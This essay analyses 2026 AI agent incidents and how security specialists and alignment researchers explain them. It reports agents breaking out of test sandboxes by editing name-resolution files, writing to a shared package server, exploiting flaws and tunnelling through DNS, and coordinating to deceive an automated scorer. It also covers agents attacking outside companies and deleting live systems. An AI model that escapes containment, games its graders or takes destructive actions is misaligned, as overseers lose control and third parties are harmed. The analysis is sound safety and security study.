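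METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence). Both scales have four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The list has 25 cases with elements of both, and in 5 the agent could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitors or erased its logs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the cases within each tier, including seven from its own system card.

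Within a tier, a case gets a higher overreach score if the act would have been harder for a human, so the score mixes propensity with capability. Neither scale records how easy the environment made the act. The entry rule excludes cases in which an agent crossed a boundary only because it was confused, so the list cannot show what share of incidents come from misalignment. It is more useful for finding circumstances that recur across cases. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

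The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). They range from robotaxi crashes to invented legal citations, and only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Those 11 include both an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop and a phishing operation in which people allegedly used Google's Gemini. Several notable late-July cases involving agents missed the cut-off.

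The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on X in which users describe AI agents acting against their instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July, and 1,664 in total for 2026 by late August.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classes one that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard. The attempt by AISI's agent to get malicious code into a real project might therefore be only a hazard, since AISI found no resulting harm. The AI Incident Database, however, could list it as a near harm.

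OpenAI began its own series of incident reports on 16 September, publishing the first six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October its page listed 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet in public, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and used it to pay for something.

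These totals also depend on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, especially when the same failure recurs or one model harms people in many places. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 websites beyond those already known, which could count as one incident or a dozen (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The OECD monitor gave the Observatory's 300-plus July cases a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). By contrast, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

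### Labels that settle the question in advance

The OECD monitor's entry on Claude, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributes the break-ins to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". Someone who sorted incidents by this wording would count the case as an engineering failure without examining what the models did. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached one. "Malfunction" is also questionable, because the models were supposed to hack in the test and their hacking worked.

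An AI system generated both the label and the reasoning behind it, and the OECD says the monitor's information does not represent the OECD's official views. The same entry lists the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", although they were trying to break into systems.

The monitor also has two entries that cover the attack on Hugging Face. The July entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), treats the agents' escape as a sign of malfunction or failed containment. The September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the attack with another event and lists the cause as "malfunction and misuse". Misuse normally means that a person used a system for a harmful purpose, which nobody did here. A count of entries would include the attack twice, with different causes.

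OpenAI's page has the opposite bias because it is a list of misalignment reports, so all 19 incidents count towards the model explanation by definition. Yet OpenAI's response to the hospital data case included stronger security controls, better grading and monitoring, and a block on live internet access during training and testing. Its automated grader had marked some of the model's responses correct, which may have rewarded the behaviour. That would be a system factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework, and it is also a fault in something engineers built.

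A more careful record would separate observations from judgements. It could include whether the connection was open, what the instructions prohibited and whether the agent wrote that it was out of scope, and mark the cause as provisional. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database partly does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". The database offers several schemes because its editors expect reasonable people to disagree about how to classify an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that none has been applied to every incident.

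Automation can make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying incidents from the database. Agreement would show that the models classify reports much as experts do, but if the reports lack the logs needed to identify a cause, the models and experts may be agreeing on a guess.

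### When several laboratories report similar events

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers as cases of models that "tried to cheat" and left their test environments. The events were less alike than that summary implies, so the fact that they occurred within a few weeks does not prove that something about the models had changed. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported no sign of cheating, and that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not exploited any unknown flaws.

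Shared training methods could explain what the events have in common. If training tasks at several companies rewarded going out of bounds, their models could have acquired similar habits. A model with such a habit should misbehave in environments built by different people. Mythos 5 did, acting against outsiders in tests by both Irregular and AISI.

Shared weaknesses in testing practice could also explain the incidents. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. If this explanation is right, tests at one organisation should produce incidents with different developers' models. This also happened at Irregular, where both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked real systems during tests. Because the two companies shared a tester, their incidents are not fully independent evidence.

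A third possibility is that the companies were all searching their logs at the same time. PBS reported that Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and CTech described an expanded investigation at OpenAI that had turned up older cases. This would explain why the disclosures came together, but not why the events occurred. The events were more spread out than the disclosures. The first three events Anthropic disclosed happened between April and July, and the fourth, disclosed in September, dates from January. Most of those on OpenAI's page are from May or June, but the full list runs from January to October.

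A larger search does not always find many more incidents. Anthropic's much larger second search found nothing else as severe as the four cases it already knew about, while OpenAI's list kept growing as it searched. The companies may have used different thresholds for what to publish, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models were worse.

A lack of reports from other developers does not mean that their models behaved well. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board until Reuters reported it. Recurrence is better evidence when every developer searches the same kinds of transcript, over the same period, for the same behaviour.

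### Why rising counts are ambiguous

The Observatory's July figure was 94% higher than its June figure. The number of incidents in such a collection is the product of several things:

recorded incidents = agent runs × misbehaviour per run × share noticed × share reported

If each of these four factors grew by 18%, the total would rise by 94%. The total could also nearly double with no change in the rate of misbehaviour per run. That rate depends on both the models and what people let them do, so even a proven increase would not show whether the model or its surroundings had changed.

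The Observatory warns that its figures vary with how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems (InternetUA, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць*, 2026). News of the attack on Hugging Face, which broke in July, could have made users more alert to odd behaviour and more inclined to post about it. Market share similarly affects comparisons between companies. TIME found it unsurprising that the major AI companies appear most often in incident reports, given their dominance.

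The Observatory also found that a larger share of cases had serious consequences. This could be because agents had access to more accounts and files, or because users were more willing to report serious cases after the summer's news. Increased use alone would not raise this share if people used agents in the same way as before.

Editorial work affects the AI Incident Database even more directly. The database added 148 incidents, up 36% from 109 in the previous three months, but Atherton cautions that many additions describe older events. The latest batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton worked backwards through local coverage there, and some of its incidents date from 2020 and 2021.

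Researchers can avoid part of this problem by counting misbehaviour in a known number of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did this for coding agents, using an automated judge. In the SWE-chat dataset, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission, in ways the judge rated severe, in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. In another dataset, from the research organisation Transluce, the rate was 0.0% of 3,671 sessions. Because these are rates rather than counts, the gap cannot come from one dataset simply being larger, but it could come from different models, users, tasks or ways of collecting the sessions. To detect a change in the models, researchers would have to take comparable samples of users and tasks over time and apply the same judge to each.

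## How security specialists and alignment researchers argue the case

Incident counts rarely show how much a leak or a model's habits added to the risk, so the public argument about the 2026 incidents has relied heavily on expert judgement. Network security professionals have mostly attributed the incidents to engineering, and alignment researchers mostly to the models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, called this polarisation counterproductive and thought both camps had made important points.

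An expert's opinion is useful evidence when it draws on knowledge that others lack. A security engineer can judge whether a competent reviewer would have caught a hole in a sandbox, and someone who has read the agents' transcripts can judge what the agents were trying to do. Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them worked from the same few company reports. The date of an opinion also matters, because some of the best-known ones came before 26 August, when OpenAI published most of the technical detail.

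### The case that the sandboxes were badly built

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, made this argument in detail in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, published five days after OpenAI's technical report. Horatau called the attack a "major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result" and mainly argued that OpenAI had not built its sandbox for hostile code. Browser makers assume that some web page will eventually break out of the browser's sandbox, so they put more barriers behind it and watch for intruders. Horatau considered OpenAI's separate containers reasonable, but called the shared package server a classic failure of isolation.

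Horatau's account also makes the June flaw look less unusual, because failing to check a signature is a familiar kind of mistake. The package server had an old function for renewing login tokens. An agent could send it a forged administrator's token with an invalid signature and get a valid token back.

Horatau concedes that almost everything OpenAI presented as a capability result is a "joint property" of the model and its environment. This claim is more defensible than the essay's title, because a joint property also depends on the model.

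Alderson, who had written in January about the problems of sandboxing agents, described an even weaker barrier around other OpenAI agents, whose activity came to light later. The sandbox blocked a common type of web request for sending data, but let agents connect to any name under Microsoft's cloud storage domain without checking that it led to Microsoft. The agents edited the file on their own machine that matches names to addresses, which let them invent a storage name and point it at any address. This case supports the engineering side better than the package server does, because the agents got through without finding a flaw in anyone's software.

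Dominic White of the security company Orange Cyberdefense called the escape "really embarrassing". *OpenAI rogue agents ran in ‘wet paper bag’ sandboxes* (van Rooyen, 2026) summarises his view as blaming basic flaws rather than AI brilliance. That description fits the storage rule, the leftover keys and the Linux flaw that agents used on 19 July. The Linux flaw was already weeks old, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), in which a Johns Hopkins cryptographer tries to assess both sides of the dispute. "Basic" poorly describes the previously unknown flaws that agents found and combined at Hugging Face.

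In October, CSO Online, a publication for security managers, interviewed half a dozen specialists for *AI agents aren't going rogue; frontier labs are skipping security basics*. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, quotes three of them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said of the Hugging Face attack that "it wasn't the fact that the agents were super smart" and blamed a hole in badly configured containment. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND said that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the leading AI companies "are not as good as they think they are".

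Wallach is right about OpenAI, but Hugging Face did notice the intrusion and stopped it. Lee treats a hole in the sandbox and a smart agent as competing explanations, although the agents needed skill to get through the hole. Michael Bell, founder of Suzu Labs, accepted both explanations. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes him as calling the agents' capabilities "a milestone" and saying that OpenAI had not isolated its models adequately.

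The specialists CSO Online interviewed also thought that AI companies reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades because the companies treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, a field in which they consider themselves the leading experts. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring, and those emails are consistent with a company that was slow to take advice. But the executives gave the release schedule as their reason, so the emails don't show that the company was slow because of pride in its safety expertise.

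Wallach cited Mistral, a French developer, as an example of better practice. Mistral reported in October that its Large 4 model had tried to operate beyond its test environment and that the company had cut it off. The case supports the claim that ordinary monitoring works when someone acts on it. An alignment researcher would emphasise that yet another developer's model had tried to leave a test.

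### The argument that the models did what they were told

Some commentators go further and deny that the models misbehaved at all. On 3 August, Kervin (2026) wrote in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* that OpenAI's models had hacked a company to cheat on a benchmark "but nobody told them not to". The outside investigators later reported that the agents' instructions did set limits. Kervin's description fits AISI's test better, because AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone.

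The computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo made a more careful version of the argument that does not depend on what the instructions prohibited. He argued that none of the models "went rogue", because they were pursuing the goals that people had assigned them. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by David Sancho of the security company TrendAI, endorses this view but distinguishes Anthropic's model, which mistook real systems for part of the exercise, from OpenAI's, which seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Anthropic's later experiments weakened the claim about its own model, but the claim about OpenAI's has held up well.

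Stolfo's argument usefully corrects talk of machines with secret ambitions, but it leaves out the agents that gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, which nobody had assigned them to do. An alignment researcher can also accept most of the argument and still attribute the agents' behavior to the model, because the complaint is about the means they used. An accountant who forges receipts after a client asks for a lower tax bill is also pursuing an assigned goal.

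### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra, who is not a security engineer, studied the agents' transcripts as one of the outside investigators. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and gone looking for answers, but found hundreds working together. She told Axios she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail" they thought about the scorer. She compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

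When someone who already worried about AI cheating is surprised, that is some evidence that the behaviour was new. But part of the surprise was about OpenAI's disclosures rather than its models. The company had said little in its first account about how the agents communicated, so anyone relying on that account would have misunderstood what happened.

Cotra argued that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. Greater capability would offset the better security, so she called for a new science, and minimum standards, for building models that are not motivated to cheat on tests.

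A security specialist can reply that defences will improve too, because a developer can use the same models to search its sandbox for flaws before an agent does. Cotra's conclusion follows only if attackers gain more from each new model than defenders do.

### Boundaries that held until stronger models arrived

Defenders of the AI companies can also argue that hindsight makes a boundary look sloppy. If a sandbox has contained every earlier model and a stronger one escapes, they can attribute the escape to the new model's capability. On this view, the engineers who built the sandbox were no more careless than a locksmith whose lock is defeated years later by a better pick.

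Evidence from outside the incidents confirms that models were changing quickly. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The review came out before the attack on Hugging Face, so hindsight cannot have influenced it.

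The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved one of AISI's complex simulated networks. The Forum nonetheless described capabilities as still on trend. The two assessments may use different trends. Also, once a model has completed a benchmark, the benchmark is not much help in measuring how far ahead that model is.

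Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the old trend helps the companies only a little. On that trend, a model as good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026. A sandbox designed with a year's margin would still have been ahead of Mythos Preview. The developers were also best placed to see the change coming, because they were running these tests to measure it.

The security engineer Thomas Ptacek doubted that the escape required a strong model. The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, in a post that Willison quotes, Ptacek guessed that a 2025 open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) could do "this kind of sandbox escape" with a suitable harness. Ptacek added that the escape was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

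Ptacek is predicting what a weak model could do in a leaky sandbox, and the capability evidence does not contradict him. Completing CyBench takes considerable skill, but an escape may not require as much. However, Ptacek was writing a month before OpenAI published its technical report, and an older model might have failed at the steps that depended on previously unknown flaws. Researchers could test his prediction without access to OpenAI's model by running a 2025 model in a sealed copy of the network with the vulnerable package server.

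How well the old-lock argument works depends on the weakness.

| Weakness | What it took to get through | Would a competent reviewer have objected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection in Anthropic's tests | Nothing | Yes |
| Storage names that OpenAI's sandbox did not verify | Editing a file on the agent's own machine | Yes |
| Package server that every agent could write to | Ordinary commands with the login OpenAI supplied | Yes |
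| Unknown flaw in that server | Finding a new vulnerability | Not to the flaw, but to relying on one server |
| Virtual machine around an agent's sandbox | Taking control of the machine | Probably not until recently |

The argument is strongest for the virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The argument fails for the first three rows, because no earlier standard of good practice approved an open connection that the tester believed was closed, and a weakness exists even if nobody has exploited it yet.

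### Where the two sides talk past each other

The disagreement is partly about terms. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system from breaking out of containment, and both from a full escape or a lasting infiltration of the company that runs the model. According to Sourbut, the first two have happened and the others remain hypothetical. A security specialist who says that nothing new happened and an alignment researcher who calls the same event a warning can therefore both be right. The specialist is usually talking about the break-in, whose methods human hackers also use, while the researcher is often talking about an escape that has not occurred yet.

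The two professions also judge fixes by different standards. Alderson points out that no security engineer would accept a fix for a known vulnerability if it worked only 99.99% of the time. Training can't meet that standard, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Alderson's example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had written that the company had "largely solved" this threat in practice, citing a benchmark in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the best model 2% of the time.

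If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.02

so *p* is about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. (Alderson's rougher estimate was 1 in 500.) An attacker who could try 1,000 times would then have a 74% chance of getting through at least once. To someone who trains models, 2% is a great improvement on what came before. To someone who defends a network against people who can keep trying, it is an open door. Neither has made a factual mistake about the benchmark.

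Some security specialists say that stronger containment would have stopped the agents, while some alignment researchers say that a better-behaved model would not have tried to get past it. They are also answering different questions, and both may be right. With these misunderstandings resolved, the two groups still disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the behaviour, whether containment can keep pace with capability, and whether a model's propensity to misbehave matters if containment holds.

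### Who saw it coming

Builders of hacking agents told Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that they had seen such escapes before. Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, described a breakout in 2019, when co-founder Anthony Pillitiere was running the company's prototype at home. The agent found the control page of a sound card, searched the web for its default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it scan machines beyond Pillitiere's own network. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin reported that an agent in a simple capture-the-flag test tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. Peña called the agent "relentless", and Armadin had to teach its agents rules of engagement.

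Antani and Peña sell such agents, but they know from practice how an agent behaves when its target is hard to reach. The 2019 case is also a fair example of a weak model in a leaky environment, since the prototype predates today's language-model agents. It shows that a program can stray through a gap without advanced reasoning, but not that the prototype would have allied with hundreds of others or knowingly carried on out of bounds.

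Many people who worry about AI risk also call the incident predictable. Sourbut wrote that specialists had warned about such behaviour for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander called it "the world's most predictable thing" and was puzzled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

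But the two groups had predicted different things. The security specialists expected that any program searching for a way to proceed would eventually use a security gap in its environment. The alignment researchers expected that a system trained to reach goals would come to seek access and resources its developers had not granted. The attack on Hugging Face fits both predictions, so the fact that it was foreseeable does not favour either explanation. Either prediction left OpenAI with less excuse for being unprepared.

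Claims of foresight are easy to make after an incident, so written records from before it deserve more weight. OpenAI's own 2024 safety report on o1 described an agent going through its host to reach a flag and connected this with power seeking. Alderson's January article identified sandboxing as a weak point, but Alderson has admitted expecting trouble among ordinary users with badly configured sandboxes, not at the leading companies.

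Kapoor and Narayanan, who had long argued that AI would develop and spread like other technologies, also admitted errors. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. These admissions support both sides, because the companies were more careless and the models improved faster than two informed sceptics had expected.

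People who agree that the event was foreseeable can still disagree about what to expect next. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Alexander thinks a mild first case is weak reassurance, because a danger may begin small and grow, or may have many more chances to do harm. The July attack gives Kapoor and Narayanan's view some support, but the agents directed most of their deception at an automated scorer, so their poor concealment from humans is limited evidence of how well they could have hidden if they had tried. Cotra expects that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better.

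### Whether containment can keep pace

Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of AI control, which limit what an agent can do whatever its motives, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike Cotra, they think further spending on control will probably achieve more than further spending on alignment. But they reject the claim, common among security specialists, that companies only have to apply thirty-year-old methods. They think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in new research and usable tools, and make their own staff adopt them.

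Their position explains the July attack better than either extreme does. On 9 July a conventional network block stopped a strong agent from connecting directly to the internet. But such a block works only where it has no exception for useful traffic, and somebody has to decide on each exception.

Later events are harder to interpret. Green noted that in late September, two months after the emergency, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS translates domain names into network addresses, and firewalls often let its traffic through. Cotra could cite this as another security hole that a motivated agent found after OpenAI was alert to the problem. A security specialist could answer that hackers have smuggled data through DNS for decades, so a careful review would have covered it, and that OpenAI at least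 caught the agent.

Each new case of this kind can be blamed on one more oversight, so more cases will not settle the question. A developer could instead measure the trend. It could give every new model the same amount of time and computing power to break out of a sealed copy of the current sandbox, and repair whatever flaws the model finds before testing the next one. Containment is keeping pace if breakouts take more time and computing power with each generation, but Cotra is right if they take less despite the repairs.

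### Whether propensity matters if containment holds

Antani and Peña recommend treating agents as potential insider threats, with few permissions and a log of everything they do on the network. Employers vet staff as well as limiting their access, so the comparison also allows for considering an agent's propensity, though its motives may seem unimportant if it cannot reach anything it could harm.

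AISI's incident is the natural test case. Bhushan (2026) stressed in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that no agent had to escape the sandbox and that the environment "did exactly what it was built to do". Bhushan attributed the problem to the agents being able to do more than anyone had meant to authorise. One could reasonably object that, for a hacking test, AISI's containment failed because it had never limited internet access. Alderson thinks the obvious lesson is to run such tests on machines with no internet connection. This would make AISI's tests somewhat less realistic, but the agents' motives would matter much less.

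That solution is not available for most agents in ordinary use, which need email, accounts and shared files to be useful. Not all security specialists think permissions are enough for these agents. At a Las Vegas security conference in August, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity argued that an agent's privileges are the wrong thing to target and that people should govern "agency itself" (SC Media, 2026).

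OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet instructions that one left in the package server changed what others did. Green is concerned that people's personal assistants, connected through email or shared documents, would provide the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Green had not seen such a worm in the wild. An assistant that can read and send messages can pass on a harmful instruction without breaking any technical limit, so its tendency to follow strangers' instructions is part of the security problem.

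The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October shows how much damage is possible when the AI involved belongs to the victim. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to a Futurism report that month on Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), that the victim's AI was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI.

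The argument over the July attack was about how much the attacking agents' skill and motives had contributed. Segal gives neither a role at Binance, because people chose the target and planned the theft. An explanation based on the model, like Cotra's for the Hugging Face attack, would therefore not fit. If Segal is right, the useful questions are what the tool had permission to do, which is a matter of engineering, and how easily an outsider could redirect it, which depends on both engineering and the model.

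## What each party gains from its explanation

Almost everyone who has publicly explained the 2026 incidents had something to gain from their explanation. Snehal Antani and Evan Peña sell the kind of agent whose escapes they described, and Ajeya Cotra works at an organisation that studies whether models are motivated to cheat. These interests don't make them wrong, but an explanation provides little new evidence if the person would have given it whatever had happened.

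An outage at Amazon is simpler than the incidents in testing because it involved a product already on the market and depended on a single decision.

### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent fix problems without human intervention.

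Amazon answered in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

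The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its post, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the change or had chosen to delete the environment, and the senior employee put much of the blame on people. The remaining dispute is whether Kiro's decision counts as a cause.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. It is right about the permissions, since narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion by any person or tool. However, the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon gave no reason to think this was as likely. A conventional script would have deleted it only if somebody had written that instruction. To call Kiro's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that the risk was about the same without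 Kiro.

Amazon's own remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, also fits awkwardly with "user error". If one user had made an ordinary mistake with one set of permissions, correcting those permissions might have been enough. Adding a check for everyone suggests that the process had lacked one. This is still an engineering explanation, but it puts the fault on the company as well as the user. The evidence for it is modest, because Amazon said that it routinely learns from small events.

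In its post, Amazon called the claim that "a second event impacted AWS" entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The company was disputing which division the event belonged to, but someone reading the post quickly would have concluded that there was no second event.

The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem of the December outage. If Amazon published it, outsiders could see what the engineers had asked Kiro to do and whether anyone had approved the deletion. Without it, the evidence supports excessive permissions as one cause, but outsiders can't tell how much Kiro contributed. They also can't judge the motives of the newspaper's sources, who were anonymous.

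### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a pattern that fits part of this case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they did not understand. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes rather than how poorly the automation had prepared them to take over.

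Limited control is the important part of the definition. The AWS engineers apparently chose to let Kiro work unsupervised, so they had some control, and blaming them is not entirely a mistake. They had less control over the company's review rules or its push for engineers to use AI tools.

The programmer Alexey Grigorev is a clearer case of someone who had control. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent misjudged what was safe to delete and erased the live site and years of course data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it handle the changes from start to finish. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting, so his self-criticism was reasonable, though it also suited Anthropic, which had not commented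 by the time the article appeared.

Amazon blamed a user again in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its shopping site in a week. It said in a post that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But the same post says an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, the tool was one of the causes, along with the old wiki and the systems that let one error spread so far.

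Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times' report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Futurism quotes the briefing note as also listing "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Amazon's staff wrote the note for colleagues, so they had less reason to protect sales of AI tools. However, whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting an error. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

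In July 2025, by contrast, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised better safeguards in the product. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, was a paying customer who had complained in public, whereas the users Amazon blamed were its own unnamed employees.

### What companies say when results are bad

Management researchers have studied this habit in annual reports for decades. James Bettman and Barton Weitz examined 181 letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974 in *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983). Companies attributed bad results to external causes beyond their control more often than they did good results. The data could not show whether managers were protecting themselves or sincerely believed their explanations. Managers plan for success, so they may see a failure as coming from outside.

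AI companies may also have a reason to blame themselves. *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (Gerald Salancik and James Meindl, 1984) covered 18 American companies over 18 years and found that managers of companies with unstable results tended to claim responsibility for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Salancik and Meindl thought the managers did this to appear in control, since investors may worry more about managers who cannot influence events than about managers who have made a mistake.

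Companies may even benefit financially from admitting fault. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens compared annual reports and share prices for 14 companies over 21 years. Companies that attributed bad events to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. This is only a correlation, and companies that expect to recover may find it easier to admit fault. Still, "we misconfigured it" can also be a self-serving explanation, because it implies that the company knows what went wrong and can fix it.

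### Why developers are pulled both ways

An AI developer that attributes an incident to a model too capable for its sandbox advertises the model, but also admits to regulators and customers that it can't control what it makes. If it blames a misconfigured test instead, it can say the problem is simple to fix, but it has to admit negligence.

OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack leaned towards model capability as the explanation. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, summarised the message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". His summary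 is harsher than the statement itself, in which OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" and said it was strengthening containment and monitoring.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejected the idea of a marketing stunt as ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, which attacked a partner, and the company did not notice for days. The columnist, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, took more seriously the suggestion that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubted that the benefit was worth the damage. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI described the attack to its advantage afterwards, but none that it staged the attack.

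Boasting about capability also carried a specific risk for OpenAI. Platformer explained that under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. One attack may not amount to "many" systems, but the more impressive OpenAI made it sound, the harder it became to argue that the model was below the critical level.

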